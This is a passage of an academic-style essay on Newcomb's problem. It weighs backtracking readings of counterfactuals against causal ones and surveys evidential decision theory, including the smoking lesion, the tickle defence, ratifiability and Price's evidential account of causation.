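A one-boxer can keep Gibbard and Harper's formula and change only how she reads its "would". If she reads the counterfactuals as backtracking ones, a different choice implies a different forecast. Suppose the Predictor is right 90% of the time about both kinds of people. Then the probability that the opaque box would be full is 0.9 if Joe were to take one box and 0.1 if he were to take both:

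U(one-boxing) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

U(two-boxing) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

The causal calculation gave both counterfactuals the same probability, and critics attacked that step immediately. Hunter and Richter (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's paradox*, disputed Gibbard and Harper's claims about which of these counterfactuals are true and how probable they are. They argued that if those claims are wrong, the method doesn't adequately represent rational choice. But anyone who rejects the causal reading still has to justify preferring another.

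### Horgan's case for a different nearest world

Terence Horgan tried to supply that reason in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981). He starts from David Lewis's view that counterfactuals are vague. On this view, we normally resolve the vagueness by keeping the past as it was until just before the "if" clause comes true, then imagining a tiny violation of natural law that makes it true. Lewis allowed that some contexts call for a special resolution, on which the past differs too. Unlike Lewis, Horgan thought Newcomb's problem was one of those contexts.

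Under the standard resolution, the nearest world where Joe does otherwise is one where the Predictor has made a mistake. Under Horgan's special resolution, the Predictor's accuracy matters more than a perfect match with actual history, so the nearest world is one with a slightly different past and a correct forecast. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, sets out Horgan's argument for using the special resolution here. It runs roughly as follows:

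1. The agent is virtually certain that the forecast is correct in the actual world.
2. This certainty doesn't rest on any belief about which act he will perform.
3. So he may disregard worlds where the Predictor errs when he decides what to do.
4. In the worlds that remain, he gets $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. The special resolution picks out exactly these worlds.

Horgan thought that two-boxers had no comparable argument. They can repeat that Joe would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes whether or not the opaque one is full, but that is true only if we already hold the contents fixed. Horgan accepted that the contents don't depend causally on the act. But he thought that they depend on it logically if the agent is certain the forecast is right, and that this logical dependence matters at least as much.

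Isaac Levi objected that taking both boxes can be poor evidence that the opaque one is empty, even if the Predictor is usually right. If the Predictor expects 990 out of 1,000 players to take one box and 10 to take both, and 90% of the forecasts in each group come true, then 108 people take both boxes, and 99 of them find the million. Horgan replied by stipulating that almost all past two-boxers got $1,000, almost all past one-boxers got $1,000,000, and the agent knows this. Craig points out that Nozick's original description already included much the same facts.

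Ellery Eells objected that Horgan's argument was circular. He said that an agent who is certain of the Predictor's accuracy *independently* of his choice already assumes that the forecast would have been different if he had chosen differently. Horgan answered that he meant only the weaker claim that the agent can infer that the forecast is probably right from premises that don't specify which act he will perform or how likely each act is. That inference involves no counterfactuals, so this reply seems to succeed.

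The move from the second step to the third is harder to defend. Joe's confidence in the forecast gives him reason to think he probably won't end up in a world where the Predictor errs, but that doesn't settle what would have happened if he had done what he in fact won't do. Nozick's case of the would-be academic illustrates the problem. If the gene and the career were closely enough correlated, the man could be nearly certain that he will either be an academic and die young or play baseball and live, even if he had no view about which career he will choose. By Horgan's reasoning, he could then disregard the worlds where he is a healthy academic, and he should take up baseball. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd needs to explain why the argument works in Newcomb's problem but not in Nozick's case.

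Horgan came to think that neither side could win, and titled a 1985 essay "Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate". He had assumed that one should justify a way of reading counterfactuals without relying on counterfactuals. A two-boxer can consistently reject this demand and say that the standard reading is right because it gives the right comparison between the acts. Craig, who favors one-boxing, thinks Horgan gave up too easily. He argues that because the dispute is about how to interpret counterfactuals, it's reasonable to demand a justification that doesn't assume one interpretation. But the demand applies to both sides, and the third step of Horgan's argument arguably fails to meet it.

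In the same period, Horgan gave a higher-stakes version of the problem, in which a hungry prisoner will die tomorrow. Taking both boxes gets him a delicious meal. If the Predictor forecast that he would take only the opaque box, it contains a note that will set him free. The prisoner is certain that the forecast is correct. Horgan guessed that most two-boxers would reluctantly take one box, then grumble later that they had missed a good meal when their release was already settled. That may be true, but a two-boxer can say the same about any temptation to act on good news.

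### Knowledge that doesn't depend on the act

In later work Horgan dropped the counterfactuals and relied only on *act-independent knowledge*, which the agent has without using any evidence about which act he will perform. The blogger thiagovscoelho (2025), in *Against Newcomb*, denies that anyone can have such knowledge that a forecast will match his choice. An agent would have to know both the forecast and the choice, or know of some mechanism that links them. If the mechanism settles what he will do regardless of his deliberation, he has no decision to make. If it leaves the result of his deliberation open, he can't be sure the forecast will match.

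The first part of this objection is too demanding. A shopper can know that a good scale will show the right weight for a bag of apples without knowing what the apples weigh. The second part overlooks the possibility that the Predictor foresees how the agent will deliberate. In that case, the agent can still weigh up the payoffs and the Predictor can still be right. So it's at least coherent for the agent to trust the Predictor before making up his mind.

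Even so, Horgan concluded only that the agent may rationally disregard the error worlds, and he could not show that rationality requires it. In *Essays on Paradoxes*, he argues that the ordinary concept of practical rationality contains standards that can conflict, and that they do conflict in Newcomb's problem. Dominance favors taking both boxes, while expected utility, as he understands it, favors taking one. Horgan would take one box because he expects to regret something either way, and he would rather regret leaving $1,000 than regret being the kind of person for whom the Predictor leaves the box empty. This explains his choice but gives someone with different regrets no reason to take one box.

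### Choosing in character

In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) give a different reason for backtracking. They hold that a decision is rational only if it fits with the agent's other beliefs, desires and dispositions. They also assume that the Predictor's success is no accident, so a causal process must lead from the agent's state of mind at the time of the forecast to her choice, and the Predictor must be able to detect signs of where that process will lead. Her psychology is therefore a common cause of her choice and the contents of the box. If she had chosen differently and still been rational, her psychology would have had to be different earlier, and so the forecast would have been different too.

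*Counterfactuals in Newcomb's Problem and the Meaning of Would, Could and Should* compares a decision to a golf swing. A golfer who plans to protect an injured shoulder by stopping her swing once she has hit the ball will swing differently from the start and hit bad shots, even though following through can't affect a ball already in the air. Taking one box is like following through, because it completes a process that began with the forecast. An agent who plans to take both boxes at the last moment will show signs of this plan to the Predictor.

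The comparison explains why a plan to fool the Predictor usually fails, but it is less clear that the comparison justifies the last part of the plan. If the golfer really could stop after a good shot without having swung differently, she should stop. A causal decision theorist thinks Joe is in that position when he stands in front of the boxes. Viger and colleagues would answer that no rational agent is in that position, because the choice has to cohere with what came before.

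This answer depends on treating a late change of mind as irrational. Viger and colleagues argue that a tiny miracle of the kind Lewis described would turn a committed one-boxer into a two-boxer at the last instant, in conflict with her whole psychological history. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and someone who suddenly found the dominance argument convincing would think she had a good reason. Viger and colleagues can reply that she would have shown signs of being open to persuasion. That seems plausible, but then the backtracking depends mostly on how good the Predictor is and much less on what rationality requires. They also object that the miracle would make the prediction wrong, contrary to the Predictor's record. But one wrong prediction in an imagined case is compatible with being right 99% of the time.

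Their account suggests an answer to the baseball case. The Predictor foresees the reasoning that leads to the choice, including reasoning about the Predictor. The gene inclines the man towards scholarship, but it presumably has no such connection with his reasoning about what his career would reveal. If he takes up baseball only to avoid bad news about his father, his choice is consistent with having the gene. We can therefore backtrack in Newcomb's problem but not in the baseball case, although this answer would be weaker if the gene were also correlated with reasoning in this way.

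Viger and colleagues also consider a case in which the player falls ill and a friend whom the Predictor never studied takes her place. They say the friend should take both boxes and hope that the player was a firm one-boxer. A causal theorist would treat the friend's decision as the same as the player's, since neither person's choice can affect what is in the boxes. Viger and colleagues think the decisions differ because only the player's choice has a common cause with the contents.

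### Does backtracking lead to one-boxing?

Alvin Plantinga gave a short argument for the case where the Predictor is God and foresees Joe's choice. If Joe took both boxes, God would have believed that he would. If Joe took both boxes and God had believed that he would, God would have left the opaque box empty. So if Joe took both boxes, the opaque box would be empty. The argument is valid on the nearest-world account, because in the nearest worlds where Joe takes both boxes, God believed he would and left the opaque box empty.

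Only the first premise backtracks. Craig argues that even the standard resolution supports this premise if God cannot be mistaken, because then no possible world combines the actual forecast with a different choice. Nozick, too, thought one should take one box if the Predictor sees the future. But neither point applies to Nozick's own Predictor, who studies the agent beforehand and could be wrong.

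Even if the backtracking counterfactuals are true, it may not follow that Joe should take one box. John Martin Fischer claimed that a two-boxer can accept them and still use the dominance argument. He rejected the view, which people often hold according to Carlson's *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* (1998), that one-boxing seems rational if the forecast depends counterfactually on the choice, and that the dominance argument seems to succeed if it doesn't.

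In his later reply to Carlson, Fischer defended this by saying that the actual past constrains our free choices. One can develop the thought by supposing that Joe takes one box and finds the million. Compare two counterfactuals about him:

- If Joe had taken both boxes, he would have got $1,000.
- If Joe had taken both boxes and the past had been the same, he would have got $1,001,000.

These two counterfactuals are consistent, because adding something to an "if" clause can change which worlds are nearest. A one-boxer who accepts backtracking can agree with both, and so can Fischer's two-boxer. But the two-boxer thinks Joe should be guided by the one that keeps the past the same, since he can only add to the past he actually has.

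Carlson calls Fischer's argument ingenious but argues that it fails. Viger and colleagues say that it still requires the choice to be independent of the forecast, and they deny that any rational agent's choice is. Fischer seems right that a backtracking counterfactual doesn't tell Joe what to do unless we add a principle about which counterfactuals should guide choice. But Fischer's two-boxer needs such a principle too. If the past would have been different had Joe taken both boxes, the two-boxer must explain why Joe should plan around a case in which it is the same.

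### What English and the story settle

Ordinary English allows both readings. *Two-boxing is irrational* borrows Kent Bach's example of a man obsessed with getting eight hours' sleep, who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. He can truly say, "If I had got up at six, I would have gone to bed at ten." Before Joe has decided, it also sounds natural for him to say that if he were to take one box, he would get a million, and bizarre to say that he would get nothing. Lewis thought that backtracking usually comes with special grammar, such as "it would have had to be the case that", and that we otherwise return to the standard reading.

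Psychological experiments suggest that it is quite easy to influence how people read a counterfactual. Tobias Gerstenberg, Christos Bechlivanidis and David Lagnado, in *Back on track* (2013), asked people whether Dan would have died if Bob hadn't shot. The answers depended on whether the researchers also asked them what would have caused Bob not to shoot. People who had to think about how the imagined situation came about tended to backtrack, while the others tended to consider only its effects.

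In *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning* (2015), Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp distinguished imagining that someone intervenes to produce an event from imagining that one observes it. Observing an event, unlike intervening to produce it, can tell us about its causes. Their model includes this distinction and allows backtracking. They tested it on six experiments of their own and four by Lance Rips, and it matched people's judgments better than several other models.

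These results make it hard to argue from usage alone that "would" must be causal or that it must backtrack. Describing Newcomb's problem with a lot of detail about how the Predictor studies people may itself encourage readers to think about causes, and so to backtrack. But it would be very odd if the rational choice changed whenever an experimenter asked an extra question, so although usage can show what people mean by a counterfactual, it can't show whether they should act on it.

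Perhaps the details of the story determine how to read the counterfactuals, even if English usage doesn't. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that if Joe is confident in the Predictor, he must think the Predictor is right in nearly all the nearby worlds where he faces the choice. Otherwise, since he might be in any of those worlds, he should worry that the Predictor is wrong in his own. If the Predictor is right throughout the nearby worlds, the nearest world where Joe takes one box has a full opaque box, and the nearest world where he takes both has an empty one. Dorst assigns the four payoffs utilities of 0, 10, 100 and 101, in ascending order. Gibbard and Harper's own formula then gives one-boxing 100 and two-boxing 10.

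Dorst assumes that the worlds Joe might be in, for all he knows, largely overlap with the nearest worlds in the sense that matters for counterfactuals. A causal theorist can deny this. The world where Joe suddenly acts against his settled disposition may be very improbable but still very near, because it differs so little from the actual world. Joe can then be confident that the Predictor is right while accepting that it would have been wrong if he had done otherwise.

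Dorst also uses an example to show that backtracking doesn't require backward causation. Suppose today is your only chance to go to the zoo. If you go, then a year ago you were one year away from going, and if you don't, you weren't. Your choice makes a difference to what was true of you a year ago, but it doesn't cause anything in the past. The example works, though this past fact is partly about today, unlike the fact that there is money in a box. Dorst concludes that causal theorists should either stop defining their theory by counterfactuals or accept a theory much closer to evidential decision theory.

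Chris Leong, in *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*, thinks that the choice is partly a matter of convention. He compares two descriptions of a Predictor called Omega. If we learn that "Omega is a perfect predictor", we tend to assume that it would be right whatever we chose, but if we learn from an infallible source that Omega will predict our choice correctly, we may take this as a fact about the actual world only. Similarly, "the first box always contains $1000" seems to hold whatever we choose, while it is unclear whether "the first box contains $1000" does. When a storyteller announces the rules of a game, we usually assume that they hold however we play.

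*Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, also by Leong, argues that we construct every counterfactual except the one that comes true, so the ones we construct needn't share the actual past. If we change only Joe's choice, he is the kind of person who takes both boxes until the moment he inexplicably takes one. Changing his past as well makes the story more consistent. Causes still come before their effects within the altered world, and we work backwards only when we construct it.

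This explains how a one-boxer can backtrack without believing that Joe changes the past. It also shows why two people might give different answers when they think they are discussing the same problem. But conventions about wording can only determine which problem someone has described. Leong acknowledges that it would be surprising if they also settled what counts as a good decision. Two people might agree that the Predictor would be right either way, in the backtracking sense, and still disagree about whether Joe should leave the $1,000.

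### Changing the background and keeping the laws

Backtracking can be as precise as intervention. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2023), by Julius von Kügelgen, Abdirisak Mohamed and Sander Beckers, gives a method that uses the same kind of causal model as Pearl's. Such a model has equations and *background variables*, whose causes lie outside the model. An intervention replaces one of the equations and leaves the background variables as they were, whereas backtracking keeps all the equations and changes the values of the background variables.

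To do this, one has to say which changes to the background are more likely or less far-fetched. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a probability distribution P_B(u\* | u), which gives the probability of an imagined background u\* when the actual background is u. Each pair of backgrounds then gets the weight

P(u) × P_B(u\* | u)

We keep only the pairs where u fits what actually happened and u\* makes the "if" clause true, then rescale their weights to add up to 1. Adding up the weights for each u\* gives the probability of that imagined background. We then use the original equations to work out what follows from each.

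Suppose Joe took both boxes, as his brain state at the time of the scan had suggested he would, and got $1,000. There are two ways he might have taken one box without breaking the model's equations. He might have had a different brain state at the time of the scan, in which case he would have got the million. Or he might have had the same brain state but changed his mind at the last moment because of some random event that the Predictor couldn't foresee, in which case he would have got nothing.

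If we treat the different brain state as nine times as probable as the random event, his expected payoff from one-boxing is $900,000. If we reverse these odds, it is $100,000. If the different brain state has a probability of only 0.1%, the expected payoff still matches the $1,000 he actually got. If its probability is zero, he would have got nothing. So keeping the equations intact doesn't by itself favor one-boxing. Much depends on where we suppose the change in the background occurred, which the formal method doesn't determine, so we have to specify it.

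Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, go further and claim that the two sides are analyzing different games. Let y be the agent's choice and g the Predictor's forecast. They write the one-boxer's assumptions as

P(y, g) = P(g | y) P(y)

Here the Predictor's algorithm fixes P(g | y), and the agent sets P(y). If the agent becomes more likely to take one box, the forecast of one-boxing also becomes more likely. The two-boxer's assumptions are

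P(y, g) = P(y) P(g)

Now the agent sets P(y), the Predictor sets P(g), and neither affects the other. Wolpert and Benford argue that these assumptions conflict, so the problem seems paradoxical only because the usual description doesn't specify which game the agent is playing. Their argument doesn't depend on how accurate the algorithm is, or on whether it runs before or after the choice.

If the choice and forecast are statistically independent, the forecast can't also be a reliable guide to the choice. But two-boxers don't have to assume statistical independence. In the causal graph of Newcomb's problem, Joe's brain state makes his choice and the forecast strongly correlated, while an intervention on his choice leaves the forecast unchanged. A causal theorist can therefore accept the one-boxer's probabilities and disagree only about whether they are the right ones to use, so specifying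 them more fully wouldn't end the disagreement.

### Why not just stipulate?

Causal theorists can answer most of these arguments by repeating that they stipulate a "would" that doesn't backtrack, whatever ordinary speakers mean by the word. *Two-boxing is irrational* accepts that Gibbard and Harper are free to do this, although it defends one-boxing. The stipulation makes the formula recommend two-boxing, but it doesn't show that the formula is a good guide to action.

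*Two-boxing is irrational* goes on to argue that a committed two-boxer can't justify his choice by aiming to get more than he would by taking one box. The paper claims that an aim stated with a counterfactual can justify an act only by producing another aim stated without one. For example, if a businesswoman wants to make more money than her rival would have made in her place, and she thinks he would have made a million, then she aims to make more than a million. The two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty, so his corresponding aim is to get more than nothing. But he can't deny that he will also get more than nothing *if he takes one box*, because the evidence still suggests that one-boxers find the million.

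A two-boxer can reply that this last step measures success by an indicative conditional, which he thinks an agent shouldn't do. By his measure, he would get nothing if he took only one box, so even the straightforward aim favors taking both. He has no obvious reason to accept the article's principle unless he already doubts that counterfactuals can justify a choice.

Michael Dummett had such doubts. In a passage that Viger and colleagues quote, he accepts that after taking one box he might be entitled to say that he would have got more by taking both, but he regards that as only a remark about how we use counterfactuals. Before choosing, he thinks, he would be a fool to ignore how probable it is that *if he takes both boxes, he will get only $1,000*. This defense of one-boxing relies on the indicative conditional and the evidence for it, so it doesn't need backtracking.

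## How evidential decision theory conditions on the choice

To follow Dummett's advice, Joe needs only a belief about what he will get if he takes both boxes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) generalizes this into the rule that an agent should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that he performs it. Joe supposes that he takes one box, much as he might suppose that it rained last night, and works out how much money he should expect to find. He then does the same for taking both. He doesn't have to imagine a different past or a mistaken Predictor, or decide which possible world is nearest.

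### Jeffrey's formula

Richard Jeffrey developed the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). His formula for the value of an act is

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) · u(O)

This is Gibbard and Harper's formula with P(O | A) in place of P(A □→ O). Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, applies it to a Predictor who is right about 99% of the time:

V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

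V(two-boxing) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

One-boxing wins even if the Predictor is much worse than that. If it is right with probability p about both kinds of people, then:

V(one-boxing) = 1,000,000p

V(two-boxing) = 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

The first is larger when 2,000,000p is more than 1,001,000, which means when p is above 0.5005. That is where the figure of 50.05% comes from. If the Predictor is better at forecasting one kind of person than the other, we need a more general condition:

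P(full | one-boxing) − P(full | two-boxing) > 0.001

EDT recommends one-boxing if the gap between the two probabilities, multiplied by the million, is worth more than the $1,000 that Joe leaves behind. In Levi's lopsided example, about 91.7% of two-boxers find the million, compared with about 99.9% of one-boxers. The gap is 0.08, so EDT still recommends one-boxing.

An evidentialist can keep using the word "would" when she deliberates. She can use "What would I get if I took one box?" to mean what she should expect on learning that she takes one box. David Lewis described the dispute in similar terms, with one-boxers convinced by indicative conditionals and two-boxers by counterfactuals. According to Price, traditional evidentialists even accept the causal theorist's counterfactuals. They can agree that a one-boxer who found the million would have had $1,001,000 if he had taken both boxes,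 but deny that this is a reason to take both. They also reject the dominance argument, because they think it is safe only when the states are *evidentially* independent of the acts.

Jeffrey's formula measures how good any proposition would be as news, even one that has nothing to do with the agent's acts. Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, recommends thinking about what decisions reveal instead of what they cause. Causes still matter when they affect the evidence. Studying helps the student pass, so he should expect to pass if he studies, and his values of V are still 8 and 4.

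Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes some attractions of EDT. An act's expected utility, on EDT, is how desirable the act is, all things considered, whereas causal theorists have to say that a rational agent sometimes chooses a less desirable act over a more desirable one. EDT's formula also gives the same answer however we divide up the possibilities, so the odd description of a dry day that caused trouble for Gibbard and Harper makes no difference.

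The theory also seems to do without the notion of a cause, which philosophers have found hard to explain. But Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, points out that we need causal judgment to identify the acts in the first place, since an act is something the agent can make true if he pleases. (The formula also requires the agent to have credences about his own acts, which some philosophers think a deliberating agent can't have.)

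### The smoking lesion

The best-known objection to EDT is a medical case like Stalnaker's, except that you are convinced smoking doesn't cause cancer. Instead, a gene causes both, by separate routes. You slightly prefer to smoke and strongly prefer not to get cancer. Should you smoke?

Suppose half the population has the gene. The figures below are invented, but any with the same pattern would work.

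| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having the gene | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of cancer with the gene | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of cancer without the gene | 5% | 5% |
| Overall chance of cancer | 25% | 10% |

If smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer −100, we get:

V(smoking) = 1 − 25 = −24

V(not smoking) = −10

EDT therefore seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure because it is a bad sign. The causal calculation puts your risk at 17.5% whatever you do, so smoking is better by 1. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz observes that almost everyone thinks the advice to abstain is wrong. Intuitions about the two boxes are much more divided.

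Lewis accused evidentialists of "managing the news" about things they can't control. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him about EDT but think Newcomb's problem doesn't prove the point. Pruss (2010), in *Newcomb and medical Newcomb*, suggests relying on the medical cases instead. A factor that affects both how people behave and what happens to them is easier to imagine than someone who reliably predicts choices, and our intuitions are more reliable about realistic cases. If realism counts, though, we also have to ask how a gene that causes cancer would get people to smoke.

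### The tickle defence

Presumably the gene would work by giving people an urge to smoke, and you can usually tell whether you have an urge. According to the *tickle defence*, once you know this, smoking gives you no further evidence about the gene.

Suppose that half the population has the urge. Of those who have it, 90% carry the gene and seven in eight smoke. Of those who don't, 10% carry the gene and one in eight smoke. Once we know whether someone has the urge, learning whether they smoke doesn't change the probability that they carry the gene. These figures produce the percentages in the table.

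Now suppose you notice the urge. Your chance of having the gene is 90% and your chance of cancer is 27.5%, whether or not you smoke. Smoking has a value of −26.5 and abstaining has a value of −27.5. If you don't notice any urge, the values are −6.5 and −7.5. EDT recommends smoking in both cases. The urge *screens off* the act from the gene, meaning that once you know whether you have the urge, the act is no longer evidence about the gene.

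Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which he called a *metatickle*, always plays the same role as the urge. Huttegger (2023) sets out the argument in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Eells assumed that a common cause leads a rational person to act by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best, and that she knows this. If she also knows what her beliefs and desires are, she learns nothing more about the cause from the act itself. Jeffrey similarly held that an agent acts on the credences and preferences he has at the end of deliberation, so once he knows those, he learns nothing further from his act.

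The metatickle also changes what EDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. If the Predictor relied on Joe's beliefs and desires, and Joe knows what they are, then the box is equally likely to be full whether he takes one box or two, so he should take both.

A one-boxer who wants to use the tickle defence only for smokers must explain why it doesn't apply to Joe. She could stipulate that the Predictor is still accurate among people with the same self-knowledge. For example, of the players who notice that they are inclined to take both boxes and then take one, 99% might find the million. But if a gene affects smoking only through a noticeable urge, then among people with the same urge, smokers would be no more likely than non-smokers to have the gene.

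Bas van Fraassen tried to get around the tickle defence by imagining a gene that affects whether people carry out an intention to smoke. Ahmed replies that you then have to choose between trying to smoke and not trying, and EDT recommends trying because it isn't evidence of the gene. Schwarz thinks this reply is right, but he has a more serious worry about introspection. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the best act in light of her actual beliefs and desires, and she can do that without knowing what they are. Many psychological theories imply that we often act on desires we don't know about.

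Ahmed suggests that deliberation might reveal the desire, because if you decide to smoke, you learn that you want to. But Schwarz points out that if you are already certain you will smoke, you have made up your mind, and the value of not smoking is no longer defined because not smoking has probability zero. If you are only fairly confident, learning that you will smoke is still bad news.

Ahmed has another argument that doesn't require full knowledge of one's desires. Suppose you know that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and that if you abstain, it will be for that reason. Then abstaining shows only that you avoid bad news, which is no evidence of whether you have the gene. So smoking isn't worse news, which contradicts the supposition.

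Schwarz answers with a more detailed version of the case. In it, you believe that the gene causes a desire so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. You also believe that all carriers smoke and that other people have at most a weak desire to. In fact you don't have the gene, but you can't tell by introspection. If you abstain, you can be confident that you don't have it, so EDT recommends abstaining. Ahmed's argument doesn't apply, because you don't know whether smoking is bad news *by your own standards*. If you had the gene, you would think smoking was worth it. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent, but if it is, the tickle defence doesn't save EDT from it.

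Brian Skyrms found a different problem, which arises during deliberation. Suppose Joe becomes more confident that he will do whichever act currently has the higher V, and that the gap between his conditional probabilities shrinks to zero as he approaches certainty about what he will do. While he is undecided, the gap is large and one-boxing looks better, so he becomes more confident that he will take one box, which shrinks the gap. Once the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing looks better and his confidence starts to fall. He ends up almost, but not completely, sure that he will take one box. He settles on two-boxing only if he was nearly certain of it at the start.

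Huttegger's solution is to let the gap close as Joe learns about his own inclinations, even if he is still undecided. In his simplest model, Joe then becomes certain, from almost any starting point, that he will take both boxes. Huttegger calls his proposal modest and accepts that EDT and CDT still conflict when the agent expects not to be fully effective. The solution also assumes that the correlation will disappear, so it helps only someone who has reason to think that reflection will uncover whatever the Predictor relied on.

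### Ratifiability

In the second edition of his book, in 1983, Jeffrey changed the rule. He thought an agent should make a *ratifiable* decision, which is one that still looks best given the probabilities he would have if he had finally decided on it. Skyrms makes this precise by dividing the possibilities into states K that the agent can't influence. The utility of an act B, given a decision to do A, is

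U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) · V(B & K)

A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. For a Predictor with 99% accuracy, this gives:

| Joe's decision | Chance that the opaque box is full | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 99% | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| Two-boxing | 1% | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Whether Joe decides to take one box or both, taking both looks better, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. The original version of EDT compares the 990,000 in the first row with the 11,000 in the second, while the test of ratifiability compares the acts within each row.

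This gives evidentialists the causal theorist's answer, but they now need causal judgments to identify which states the agent can't influence. Skyrms argues that once we know those states, it is simplest to maximize causal expected utility directly.

The rule also gives no guidance in some cases. If the man who met Death decides to go to Aleppo, staying in Damascus looks better, and the reverse is true if he decides to stay, so neither decision is ratifiable. In another case, a demon that always predicts correctly rewards the agent for doing what it predicted, with 1 unit for the first act and 2 for the second. Both acts are ratifiable, so the rule allows the agent to choose the smaller reward.

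Ratifiability also depends on a close link between deciding and acting. Jeffrey credited van Fraassen with a problem case based on the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners can each inform on the other or keep quiet. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both inform. Suppose the other prisoner is a clone. If a prisoner has decided but isn't certain he will follow through, what he finally does can still be evidence, beyond the decision itself, of what his clone does.

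### Are there realistic cases against EDT?

Ahmed doesn't follow Jeffrey towards two-boxing. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), his book-length defence of EDT, he examines supposed real-life Newcomb problems, including medical and economic ones, and rejects most of them. He uses the tickle defence against the medical examples. The only realistic cases he accepts are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. If each prisoner thinks the other is likely to decide as he does, EDT recommends keeping quiet and CDT recommends informing. Neither answer is obviously wrong, so the case doesn't count against EDT.

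This is a good reply to anyone who claims that EDT gives absurd advice in everyday life. But Schwarz thinks that Newcomb's problem is less far-fetched than it seems, because the agent only has to *believe* that someone has predicted the choice. He imagines giving you a pill that blocks new memories for a few minutes, then offering you a transparent box with $10 in it and an opaque box that contains either $1,000 or nothing. Your winnings go to charity. He tells you that you faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that he filled the opaque box today only if you took one box then. You have seen him correctly foresee many people's choices, though those people might be paid actors. Schwarz thinks many people in your position would be more than 80% confident that he was telling the truth. With these amounts, EDT favors one-boxing if the opaque box's probability of being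 full is more than 0.01 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Schwarz also mentions Michael Resnik's suggestion that Calvinists who believe in predestination effectively face a real-life Newcomb problem.

Schwarz doesn't think the cases need to be realistic. Even one coherent case where EDT gives clearly bad advice would be a serious problem for the theory. Ahmed can hardly object to imaginary cases in general, since he uses several against CDT, including bets on the past.

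Ahmed uses another case, described in Weirich's (2015) review of his book, to challenge the complaint that one-boxers could have done better. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the Predictor forecast one-boxing. Before opening the opaque box, the agent bets on whether the forecast was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. A causal theorist may take both boxes and bet on "right", which makes her $25 whatever the forecast was. If she had taken only the opaque box and bet on "wrong", she would have made $75 either way.

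Ahmed concludes that causal theorists can't object that a one-boxer knowingly passes up something better, because an agent who follows their theory makes the same mistake over two choices. Weirich replies that an agent controls each choice directly but a sequence only indirectly, so a causal theorist can object to knowingly passing up something better in a single choice but not in a sequence. This makes CDT consistent, but a principle against missing out on money is uncomfortable to defend if it stops applying when the agent makes a second choice.

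### Price's evidential account of causation

Price thinks evidential and causal decision theory needn't conflict, because our idea of causation already depends on what a deliberating agent should treat as evidence. He models this view on Lewis's account of chance. According to Lewis's *Principal Principle*, your credence should normally match what you think the objective chance is. Lewis made an exception for agents who have information from the future, for example from a reliable crystal ball, and who should base their credence on that information instead.

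Price argues that this exception is hard to combine with CDT. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, discuss two of his examples. In the first, God offers you a bet on a fair coin. A winning bet on heads pays 100, and a winning bet on tails pays 50. Going by the chances, the expected payoff is 50 for heads and 25 for tails. Then Satan, who can see the future, tells you that the coin lands tails on about 99% of the occasions when you bet. If you trust him, the expected payoff is about 1 for heads and 49.5 for tails. Price thinks it is obvious that you should bet on tails.

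The second example adds two boxes. The transparent box holds a thousand. A fair coin will be tossed tonight, and the opaque box will contain a million if it lands tails and nothing if it lands heads. Satan's crystal ball shows that the coin lands tails for 99% of the people who take only the opaque box and heads for 99% of those who take both. If this news from the future overrides the coin's even chances, you should take only the opaque box. But your choice doesn't seem to influence the coin, so CDT recommends taking both. Price thinks that Lewis can't consistently accept the crystal ball's guidance in one example and reject it in the other.

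To remove the conflict, Price proposes that B depends causally on A if and only if an expert agent would take P(B | A) to differ from P(B) when calculating V for bringing about A. On this definition, taking one box makes tails more likely, which is a strange causal fact, but it means that CDT recommends one-boxing too. Price accepts that a choice can influence an event it seems unable to affect, which most one-boxers avoid saying. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, apply the same idea to the Predictor. If declining the $1,000 causes the Predictor to have put the million in the box, causal theorists should also decline the $1,000.

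Price recommends one-boxing in the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem. But in more realistic cases he sides with causal theorists, and he thinks evidentialists should do the same.

Price expects critics to call this a verbal trick, and the objection has some merit. A causal theorist could accept Price's use of the word "cause" and use another word for the kind of influence that Joe lacks over the forecast. But she would then have to explain why that kind of influence should guide choice. Price's definition already provides an explanation, since it defines causation by its role in deliberation.

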